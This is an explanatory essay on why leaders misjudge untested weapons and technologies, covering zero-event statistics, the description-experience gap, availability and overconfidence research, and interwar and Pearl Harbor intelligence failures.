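# How leaders misjudge threats they have not yet seen in action

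## Estimating a threat that has no record

Political leaders, military commanders, intelligence chiefs and, more recently, the heads of AI companies sometimes have to decide what to do about a weapon, a technology or an AI system before anyone has used it in earnest. They can draw on test results, exercises, intelligence reports, comparisons with older weapons and the advice of specialists, but they have no past attacks or accidents to count. Some leaders have dismissed dangers that turned out to be real, while others have spent heavily, or gone to war, over dangers that did not exist.

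A novel threat is a danger from a technology or capability that the person judging it has never seen in real use. First use is the first time anyone uses the capability outside tests and exercises. A weapon can be old and still lack the kind of first use that matters to a planner. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, once gave the example of submarines with advanced sensors and weapons, which had never fought each other.

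Technological surprise is the gap between what people expected a technology to do and what it did, whether that was more or less than expected. The device need not be new. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research, gives the German invasion of France in 1940 as one example. Germany did not yet have its heavy tanks, and gained its advantage by massing the tanks it had, with mechanised infantry and air support, at weak points in the French line.

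Who is surprised also matters. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call a surprise "strategic" only if it catches a decision-maker responsible for policy and forces a major response. Their example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. It shocked the US policy community, which had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the Chinese publications. Expert knowledge within a country is of little use to a leader who has not received it or does not believe it.

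### Two opposite errors

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" in his foreword to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of the warnings that preceded the Japanese attack of 1941 (passage reprinted on the business blog SKMurphy, 2018). In his account, a contingency that nobody has considered seriously looks strange, so people think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. This reasoning is circular and uses no evidence about the danger, so the low probability reflects only how little thought anyone has given it.

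Schelling argued that war with the United States was a long shot for Japan, but that once Japan had decided on war, attacking Pearl Harbor hardly looked reckless. He did not claim that the attack had been likely. A planner who considers only how likely a threat is overall can miss a danger that becomes quite probable after one earlier step.

US intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came years earlier than expected; Langan Riekhof and Lin put the gap at five years or more. American officials knew that such a bomb was possible, since their own country had built one, but they misjudged when the Soviets would have it. Langan Riekhof and Lin also describe a habit of assuming that what has not happened yet probably will not happen, which pushes estimates too low.

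The opposite error is to credit an untested capability with decisive power. In *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, Tracy (2026) recalls that before poison gas was widely used in the First World War, people imagined it as a treacherous weapon with no possible defence. Soldiers then found defences, including gas masks and even rags soaked in urine. Tracy observes that new weapons spend long periods in development and only short periods in war, so forecasters can work for years with few real-world results to correct them. In another of his examples, the American missile-defence plans of the 1980s, defence circles remained enthusiastic about directed-energy weapons although sceptics pointed out that nobody had yet built many of the planned technologies even in a laboratory.

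Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that new technologies by definition come with little operational experience, and that users' trust in them swings between irrational scepticism and overconfidence. The same leader may dismiss what a new system reports at one point and rely on it too heavily at another.

Neither overestimating nor underestimating a new threat is the safe error in general. Tracy finds that military history is full of predicted revolutions that never came. The National Academies committee holds that a missed innovation is more likely than a failed one to harm national security. These claims are compatible, since one concerns how often forecasters go wrong and the other concerns the harm that results. But the committee was advising on research budgets, where overestimating a technology results in a wasted programme.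 The harm from an overestimate depends on what a leader does about it. In 2002 the US intelligence community assessed that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, US forces found no evidence of them.

### Four factors in an estimate

A threat estimate is a judgement of how likely a capability is to work and be used, and how much harm it would do after defences. People who give it as a single word, such as "grave" or "remote", can agree on the word for different reasons. It is easier to examine as a product of four factors:

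expected harm = (chance that it works) × (chance that someone uses it, if it works) × (harm per use, without defences) × (share of that harm that gets past defences)

Suppose two analysts assess the same untested weapon over the coming year, and suppose for simplicity that an adversary would use it at most once.

| Factor | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 0.5 | 0.9 |
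| Chance of use, if it works | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deaths per use, without defences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that gets past defences | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Expected deaths | 900 | 450 |

B is much surer than A that the weapon works, yet expects half the harm because B has more confidence in the defences. A minister who heard only how sure B is about the weapon would think B was the more alarmed of the two. The table also shows that further inquiry would be most useful on the defences. Adopting B's view of the defences alone would lower A's estimate from 900 to 250, a factor of 3.6, while adopting only B's view of whether the weapon works would raise it to 1,620, a factor of 1.8.

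Expected deaths are an average, which leaves out a difference that matters for preparation. A sees a 10% chance of an attack that kills 9,000 people, while B sees an 18% chance of one that kills 2,500. A hospital planner would want to know which of them is right, even if their averages were equal.

The historical errors involved different factors. People who feared gas before 1915 mainly misjudged the share that gets past defences. Analysts of the Soviet bomb and the Iraqi programmes misjudged whether the capability existed at all, which is part of the chance that it works. The factors also depend on one another. An adversary who learns that the defences are good has less reason to attack, so an analyst who lowers the estimate of the share that gets through should also reconsider the chance of use.

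Splitting an estimate into factors can hide what the factors omit. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with between four and eight branches, and found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out. The four factors also omit things, such as the harm a government does by overreacting, and a reader who sees a product of four numbers may not notice.

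*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several pessimistic bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the level stated for each bound. If an analyst gives each of the four factors a value with only a 5% chance that the truth is worse, and the four uncertainties are independent, the chance that all four are worse is about six in a million. A leader who receives the product of those values as a "cautious" estimate cannot tell how unlikely that combination is.

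### What "never seen" proves

Leaders often cite an empty record as a reason for calm. The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances the event has had to occur. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. An official who serves for 30 years under a danger of 1% a year has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of retiring without having seen it. Over a four-year term, the chance is 96%. Most people who have held the post will therefore truthfully report that it never happened in their time.

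The same formula can be solved for p to find how large a danger an empty record leaves open. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the method to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The largest p that would still produce an empty record 5% of the time is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. It works well with more than about 30 trials and tolerably with fewer. At 20 trials it gives 15%, against an exact value of 14%.

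After thirty quiet years, the risk could still be nearly 10% a year. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 300 quiet years. Eypasch and colleagues found similar uncertainty in surgery when they gathered published reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or life, but the upper bound on the true rate still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the report.

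The bound is the highest risk that the record does not rule out, and it is a mistake to read it as the most likely value. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8%. The observed frequency is zero, which is not a believable estimate either. But doctors know that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. An analyst might start from that figure and judge, before seeing the results, that the new agent's risk is 95% likely to be below 0.75%. Updating on the 167 patients then gives a best estimate of 0.022%, about one eightieth of the bound.

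When a threat has no record, much of the estimate comes from what the analyst believed beforehand. This is true even of analysts who try to start from no opinion, because several standard "neutral" starting points give very different results when nothing has happened. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten trials without an event, the value that the risk has a 95% chance of lying below ranges from almost zero to 24%, depending on the starting point. Two honest analysts can therefore differ widely on the same evidence. For a novel threat, the starting point usually comes from an older weapon, and analysts will dispute how closely the two resemble each other.

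Using the upper bound to be on the safe side can backfire. In a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, a newborn girl was the first child to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three upper bound for the false-positive rate, the calculated chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. A best estimate that drew on expert knowledge of the test gave 5.3%, so the cautious figure had made the disorder look less likely. Likewise, if an attack-warning system has never raised a false alarm, an officer who assumes a high false-alarm rate out of caution will underrate the chance that the first alarm is real.

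### When the danger itself is changing

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains that the rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability. Surgery comes reasonably close to meeting that requirement, but a technology under development does not, because its capability has changed since the early trials.

If a threat has a 0.1% chance of striking in its first year and that chance doubles every year, the chance of five quiet years is about 97%. The danger in the sixth year alone is 3.2%, slightly more than in the first five combined, and by the eighth year it is 12.8%. An official who estimated the danger by averaging over the quiet years would underestimate it by more each year, even as the record supporting the estimate grew longer. Threats can also become less dangerous over time, as gas did for soldiers who had masks.

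The estimate therefore depends heavily on which years count as trials. If an adversary acquired a weapon five years ago, the 25 years before that provide no evidence about whether the adversary will use it. Five trials without an event give an exact upper bound of 45% a year, which is almost no information. The trials are also not independent, because adversaries watch each other and one attempt changes the chance of the next.

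This difficulty is acute with AI. Developers and outside testers assess frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at the time) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and pre-deployment evaluations, which test what a model can do before its general release. The results mostly show whether a capability works and give much less information about who will use it or how well defenders will cope. When a new model can do things its predecessor could not, a year without incidents involving the predecessor is weak evidence about the new one.

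### Bad judgements and bad outcomes

People judge an earlier estimate of a threat by whether the threat later appeared. For a single event, this is mostly unfair. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it happens, that does not prove the forecast wrong, because such events happen about once in 50 times. Likewise, a leader who ignored a real danger and suffered no harm has not shown good judgement.

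Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it can be judged only over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 50 independent events a 2% chance, we should expect one to occur, and there is a 64% chance of at least one. If the true risks are 2%, five or more will occur only about 0.3% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of poor calibration. These figures assume the events are independent, but fifty forecasts that rest on one mistaken assumption about an adversary can all fail together, and those failures are closer to one mistake than to fifty.

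Leaders rarely face 50 comparable novel threats, and few people go back to check old forecasts, a complaint Tracy makes about predictions of emerging weapons. Many estimates also omit the probability needed to check them. An assessment that Iraq "has continued" its programmes can turn out true or false, but a later reader can't tell whether the analysts were 70% sure, which may have been reasonable, or 99% sure, which was not.

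It is fairer to judge a single decision by what the leader could have known at the time, which of the four factors the estimate got wrong, and whether the evidence then available supported the figure. This requires reconstructing what was known beforehand, as Wohlstetter did for Pearl Harbor, because the danger looks clear today only in light of the disaster.

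## How people judge dangers they know only by description

A leader who has never seen a weapon used has to rely on other people's reports, often a briefing that states the odds and the likely damage. Psychologists call a choice based on such a summary a "decision from description". A "decision from experience" is based on outcomes the person has observed, as when someone decides whether to cross a busy street. People treat a rare danger differently in the two cases, even when the odds are the same.

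### The same gamble, read and sampled

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared decisions based on description with decisions based on experience, using six pairs of gambles and 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, and each press showed one random outcome from the gamble behind that button. Presses were free, and students could make as many as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

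The pair of options most like a threat was a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read these odds, 64% chose the certain loss, much as a government might pay for a defence it may never need. Only 28% of the students who sampled outcomes instead chose it. The rest gambled, although the gamble's average loss (3.2 points) was slightly larger.

Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every pair, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, whether it was a loss or a gain, although in one pair the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

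The researchers inferred these weights from choices and did not ask for estimates, so a student could believe that the large loss had a 10% chance and still give it little weight. The choice between the two losses also does not prove that readers worried too much, because the certain loss was slightly the better option. The claim that people give too much weight to rare events they read about rests mainly on the many experiments behind prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice.

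Most students who sampled stopped early. The median was 15 presses across both buttons, or about seven each, and a 10% event has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. Students' choices depended heavily on what they happened to see. In the loss pair, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%, so a student who saw the loss early on might still neglect it.

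### Why both errors follow

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the gap with a disagreement between parents and doctors about a common childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors can read the same figures, but they have also vaccinated many children and rarely seen either reaction.

A newly appointed minister and a veteran adviser can disagree about the threat from a weapon even if both remember the estimated risk correctly. The minister, who has just read that an attack has a 2% chance this year, will tend to act as if the chance were higher. The adviser, who has heard such figures for thirty years without an attack, will tend to act as if it were lower, although thirty years is too short a record to prove much.

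Most leaders have both a description of a danger and some experience. In later experiments, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they favoured the gamble. A warning may therefore be most effective when it is new and lose its effect over months without an incident, although the danger has not changed.

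These results may not fully apply to leaders, because the students were playing for less than a dollar and the odds behind each button stayed fixed, unlike those of a weapon still under development.

### How much small samples explain

What a government can do about the gap depends on its cause. Longer records and other countries' experience should help if people neglect rare events only because they have seen too few cases, but will not be enough if people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen at their true frequency.

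Fox and Hadar reanalysed the Technion data in 2006 and attributed nearly all of the gap to sampling error. They reasoned that students who had never seen the large loss had no particular reason to fear it, and that no new theory of choice was needed. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Barron and Ursino argued that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 28 publications with more than 70,000 choices. It found that the gap was robust and that small samples were its largest cause, but part of the gap remained in studies that had almost eliminated sampling error. The gap was also larger for some kinds of gamble than for others, so the 36 points from Haifa are not a general measure of its size.

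Small samples are the largest known cause of the gap between how people judge dangers from description and how they judge them from experience. A novel threat is the most extreme case because it has never been used, so officials cannot find real cases to study however diligent they are.

### Dangers that are easy to picture

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman named in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, people listened to lists of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether their list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another group tried to recall the names and remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others.

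McKelvie (1997) reproduced the effect of fame. Tversky and Kahneman also found in their 1973 paper that most people think letters such as K are more common at the start of English words than in third place, when the reverse is true. They explained this by the ease of recalling words by their first letter, but Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested the idea on German letters and found that availability did not predict people's estimates.

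Because of the availability heuristic, people rate a threat as greater when a similar attack is recent or easy to picture, and as smaller when none comes to mind. McDermott (2026) points out in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that as first-hand memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fades, images of the destruction come to mind less readily and do less to restrain leaders. Nuclear weapons could therefore seem less dangerous even if the arsenals have not changed.

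Leaders have no memories of a new weapon in use, but a briefer can give them an imagined example. McDermott describes a study by Scott Plous in which people judged a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union to be more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. This is impossible, since the second category includes the first. Plous presented the result as a case of anchoring, in which a starting figure or idea pulls later estimates towards it. McDermott uses it to show how persuasive a coherent story can be. On either reading, a briefer who adds plausible steps to a scenario can make it more believable, even though each added step makes the whole scenario less probable.

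### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new they were, how well science understood them and how much control exposed people had over them. Two groups of characteristics accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Slovic called one "dread risk", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other was "unknown risk", which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects.

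In one of these studies, several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while experts on risk put it 20th. The experts' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths fairly closely, while the public's ratings followed how much people dreaded each item.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated an early study from this programme with an American online sample and found much the same two dimensions almost forty years later. This pattern in the ratings is a correlation and does not establish that making a hazard more dreadful would raise a given person's estimate. The experts are also an imperfect standard. Counting average deaths makes sense for cars, but a technology with a small chance of a very large accident may have killed almost nobody so far.

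Slovic found that people treated unfamiliar hazards with suspicion, while Schelling remarked that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Both can be right, because Slovic's researchers asked their subjects about each hazard, whereas Schelling was describing contingencies that nobody had raised. A leader may ignore an unfamiliar threat until an adviser names it, and then overrate it because it is unfamiliar.

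### Growth that looks slow at first

People consistently underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Wagenaar and Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the answer was roughly 22,000. In tasks like this one, it was not unusual for two thirds of the subjects to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their estimates.

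Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found the same error among Americans, who in March 2020 judged the growth of coronavirus cases to be closer to linear than it was. Instructions reduced the error in their experiments, contrary to the 1975 result, and also raised support for social distancing.

A threat that keeps doubling is easy to underestimate early on. Suppose the number of targets a weapon can reach has doubled each year, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. An official who assumes the number will keep rising by 4 a year will expect 28 after five more years, but continued doubling gives 256. If the government needs four years to build a defence, it has to begin while the weapon still looks minor.

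This bias leads to an underestimate only if the growth continues. Most growth eventually slows, and an analyst who extends the curve mechanically can overestimate by as much as someone judging by intuition underestimates. Progress in AI is a current example, and expert forecasts of it have to be compared with results rather than presumed too low.

### When fear drowns out the odds

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. A central piece of evidence was an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock.

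| Median payment to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose eighteenfold between the lower and the higher probability, while the amount they would pay to avoid an electric shock rose by less than half. Probability neglect therefore makes people respond too strongly to a frightening danger when it is remote, and can make them respond too weakly when it is nearly certain.

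Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) found a similar insensitivity to probability when people chose between medicines with unpleasant side effects. The behaviour has some support beyond the original experiment, but the explanation is less certain. Both studies compared money with something that has no obvious price. People may respond weakly to probability because they are afraid, or because they find it hard to put a value on a shock or a side effect.

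McDermott describes a related tendency, the prominence effect, which affects leaders' decisions more than their estimates of the threat. Leaders have to justify what they do, and protecting their own citizens is the easiest justification to defend, so it can outweigh very large harms to other people. Two governments could agree that an attack has a 1% chance and still respond differently if only one of them counts the harm its response would cause abroad.

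### Whether officials judge better than students

Leaders have more knowledge, more practice and better advisers than the subjects of most of these experiments, and they have strong reasons to be right. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested whether these advantages improve their judgement. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four colleges for mid-career and senior staff. Participants estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, but some were forecasts.

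The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A comparison group of 775 people recruited online took one of the same surveys and was about equally overconfident.

Friedman scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250. A person who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. At the officials' actual accuracy of 57%, saying 90% averages 0.354, while saying 57% averages 0.245. The average score over all questions was 0.280. The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones,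 but their excess certainty cancelled out that knowledge, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

Overconfidence of this kind leads officials to overestimate some threats and underestimate others. An official who is 90% sure that an adversary has a weapon is probably too alarmed, and one who puts the chance at 10% is probably too relaxed.

Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever the question proposed. For example, some judged the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others judged the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%. The wording of a question can therefore shift an analyst's estimate before they consider any evidence. Asking whether an adversary's weapon works inflates the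 threat, while asking whether the defences will hold should make it look smaller.

Brief training improved officials' judgments. Friedman had a random subset of officials spend about two minutes reading a page on how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. They still did worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown whether the benefit would last a week or persist in a crisis.

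The surveys measured quick judgements, which is not how governments normally decide on a threat. Results from studies of actual intelligence work are more mixed. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them too cautious, while Miller found that 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Review and editing may correct some of individuals' overconfidence. But Friedman notes that senior members of the George W. Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, instead relying on an intuition that the country would be easy to stabilise.

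### What high office adds

Practice improves judgement mainly when people find out whether they were right. McDermott contrasts weather forecasters, who predict rain every day and soon see the result, with leaders judging untested military technology, who have few results to learn from. She expects the problem to be worst in regimes dominated by one ruler. Such rulers reached power partly by trusting their instincts, and they tend to choose advisers for loyalty over competence. She argues from psychology and political history, and does not test her argument on estimates of new weapons.

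She also reports that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not other people's. This suggests that a government facing a new threat will expect its own defences to be ready sooner than they will be, while judging the adversary's timetable more accurately. That would lower its estimate of the harm that gets past its defences, but not change its view of the weapon itself.

Personal contact with other leaders can also outweigh a long written record. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in late 2025, Donald Trump said he was not worried and mentioned his "great relationship with President Xi". McDermott treats this as a leader trusting a personal impression over an objective assessment. It also fits the pattern in decisions from experience, with a few pleasant meetings as the sample. However, Trump's public reassurance is weak evidence of how he privately judged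 the danger, since he may have had diplomatic reasons for it.

Power may make the world look more threatening. Pomeroy (2025) found this in *The Damocles Delusion*, contrary to the usual assumption in theories of international relations that stronger states feel safer. In his first experiment, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months, with a 10% chance of eventually using it against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour, and others that the two were about equal. Those leading the more powerful country rated the threat 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

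A second experiment, with 1,434 American adults, added a condition in which the respondent's country was weaker. People leading the powerful country were more inclined than those leading the weaker one to think the neighbour aggressive (by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale) and more willing to attack its nuclear sites (by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale). Pomeroy argues that this is because feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition, including their existing suspicions of others.

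He then looked for the pattern outside experiments. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russian power had grown were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. In a 142-million-word collection of American government documents from the Cold War, terms for hostile adversaries appeared in contexts more like those of terms for American strength than those of terms for American weakness.

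Several kinds of evidence support the finding, but each has a weakness. The effects on perceived threat were small, and the respondents in both experiments were members of the public. The Russian and Cold War results are correlations, which may arise because governments that feel threatened build up their strength. The evidence for the role of intuition is weaker still. Pomeroy treated agreement that it was better to take risky military action now as a sign of intuitive thinking. But respondents given the powerful country had read that a strike had a 90% chance of success, compared with 5% for those given the weak one, and with those odds someone calculating coolly would also be readier to strike. An earlier experiment by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero found that people on the stronger side perceived less military threat.

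If Pomeroy is right, a powerful government may overestimate both an adversary's hostility and its own ability to win. McDermott describes simulated war games in which more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Overestimating hostility raises the harm a government expects from the adversary, while overconfidence lowers it, so the two errors can partly cancel in that estimate. But both make a preventive war more attractive.

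### Whether the biases predict anything

Many biases affect how people judge a danger, and because some lead them to overestimate it and others to underestimate it, a historian can explain any mistake afterwards. The historian can say that quiet years dulled a government's attention if it ignored a threat, or that the briefing was too vivid if it overreacted. An explanation that fits every outcome doesn't help an official who has to decide today.

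The objection is correct about most historical uses of these findings, because the writer already knows which error occurred. It applies less to the experiments, because researchers varied one condition at a time and several predicted the direction of the effect before collecting the answers. Someone estimating a threat can apply the same discipline by recording the conditions first.

| Condition that an observer can check beforehand | Expected error | Evidence |
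|---|---|---|
| The leader has just read the odds and has no quiet record to set against them | Gives the threat too much weight | Many experiments, with small stakes |
| The leader has served through a long quiet period | Gives the threat too little weight | Many experiments, with small stakes |
| A recent attack or a detailed scenario makes the danger easy to picture | Estimate too high | Good for judgements of frequency |
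| The capability is growing exponentially and the leader extrapolates by eye | Estimate too low | Strong, provided the growth continues |
| The outcome is horrifying and its probability is small | Response too strong | Moderate, and the role of emotion is disputed |
| Analysts have considered only one hypothesis | That hypothesis seems too likely | Large survey of officials |
| The leader's state is much stronger than the adversary | Adversary seems too hostile | Several studies by one author |

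A researcher could test these predictions by giving the same briefing to newly appointed officials and to veterans of a quiet period, then recording how much each would spend on a defence. If the veterans consistently chose to spend more, either the account from Haifa would be wrong about officials or some other difference between the groups would outweigh the effect it describes. The researcher would have to separate length of service from specialist knowledge, since veterans may also know more about the weapon.

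The table is much less useful when several conditions hold at once. For example, a veteran of thirty quiet years may receive a vivid briefing about a weapon whose range doubles every year. The experiments mostly isolated one influence at a time, so they do not establish which will prevail, or whether the veteran will overestimate or underestimate the danger.

A different criticism is that the biases partly result from how psychologists test people. Peterson and Beach reviewed the field in 1967 and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Many of the experiments they reviewed let subjects learn from samples, whereas the 1970s research that gave human judgement its poor reputation relied largely on written problems. This is a good reason to doubt that people are equally poor judges of things they meet every day, but it applies less to novel threats, because leaders learn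 about those in writing.

In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Other evidence indicated, correctly, that the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that organising the work around the chance that Iraq was building nuclear weapons may have made the analysts more inclined to conclude that it was. A reviewer recording the conditions of their work at the time could have noted this narrow focus and predicted an overestimate without knowing what the tubes were for. But Friedman chose the case after its outcome was known, so it illustrates the prediction without testing it.

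## What intelligence services look for, and who gains from a high or low estimate

Governments have sometimes held accurate information about a new weapon and still met it unprepared. A report can influence a decision only if someone collects the information, someone works out what it means, the result reaches the people in charge, and a leader accepts it. A report about a new weapon can fail at any of these four steps, and its chance of getting through them all is the product of its chances at each. If a true report about a familiar weapon has a 90% chance at each step, it gets through all four 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If a report about an unfamiliar weapon has a 70% chance at each step, the figure is 24% (0.7⁴), and perfect collection would raise it only to 34% (0.7³). These percentages are invented, but they show why better spying alone may not help much.

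Langan Riekhof and Lin give examples from each step. Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises, so observers collected misleading evidence. In Vietnam in 1968, American analysts detected a Communist build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. Before the attacks of September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. Some leaders ignore expert warnings that do not fit their agenda.

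### What American intelligence noticed between the wars

In *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002), Thomas Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, used nine case studies to examine how well US Army and Navy intelligence understood innovations in the Japanese, German and British armed forces between 1918 and 1941. Carrier aviation, amphibious landings and combined-arms tank warfare emerged in this period. Forest (2003) summarises the book in *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*.

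The Americans did worst on Japan. Because Japan was secretive and the Americans had misconceptions about how it fought, they poorly understood weapons and methods that Japan had designed to counter its rivals' better technology. However, their observations of Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft.

American attachés (officers posted to embassies) in Germany were talented and had close contacts in the German forces, and they learned some of the country's most closely guarded military secrets. Information about German and British tank forces helped shape the doctrine and organisation of American ones. But American intelligence never properly understood German air doctrine and capabilities, or German work on ballistic and cruise missiles. The services missed some innovations completely, and collected accurate information about others without seeing why it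 mattered.

In these cases, Mahnken found that intelligence services were more inclined to follow established weapons than to search for new ones. They paid more attention to small improvements in weapons already proven in war than to technology and doctrine that nobody had yet demonstrated in combat. They also recognised foreign innovations more easily in areas that their own forces were exploring than in areas that their own forces had ignored or rejected.

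An intelligence service that waits for proof in combat will always recognize a new threat too late, because only first use can supply that proof. A country's own experiments also influence how it estimates threats, but this influence is harder to notice. An army may be right to reject a weapon for its own purposes, but an adversary with different problems can find it worth having. Japan, for example, expected to fight richer navies and had reasons to pursue methods that the United States did not need.

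These findings describe what the services missed. The innovations that Forest mentions all turned out to matter, so they don't show how often attachés reported weapons that came to nothing. A service that looked harder at unproven ideas would also raise more false alarms. Mahnken judges the services fairly generously, given how little money and staff they had, and disputes earlier studies that portrayed them as ineffective.

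### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor contains the best-known account of how true reports get overlooked. She called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it noise. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals about Japan in 1941, but that these arrived among many more reports that pointed elsewhere and were easy to pick out only after the attack. The historian David Kahn later objected that no intercepted message had mentioned a plan to attack Pearl Harbor. If he is right, the main failure was in collecting intelligence, and better analysis would not have helped much.

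The Navy Court of Inquiry, whose report was printed by the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), supports Kahn about the Japanese carriers. It found that nobody had received any information that they were heading for Hawaii. Searching for them would have taken a lot of planes. The court estimated that an attacking carrier would be about 700 miles away at dusk the day before. A circle of that radius is about 4,400 miles around, and a plane that can see 25 miles to each side covers 50 miles of it, so a full search takes about 90 planes a day. Because the same planes and crews cannot fly every day, the court put the number required at 180 to 270. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had 69 patrol planes, and the Army had six suitable bombers. Kimmel ordered no routine long-range search, so that the planes could help prepare the fleet for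 war.

Some signals did point to Pearl Harbor as the target. In January 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo reported a rumour of a planned surprise attack there. His embassy discounted it because people in Japan were unlikely to be talking about a real plan, reasoning that would dismiss any leak. The Navy Department told Kimmel that it did not believe the rumour either. In September, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report on the ships in them. American codebreakers read the message, but Washington did not send it to Kimmel.

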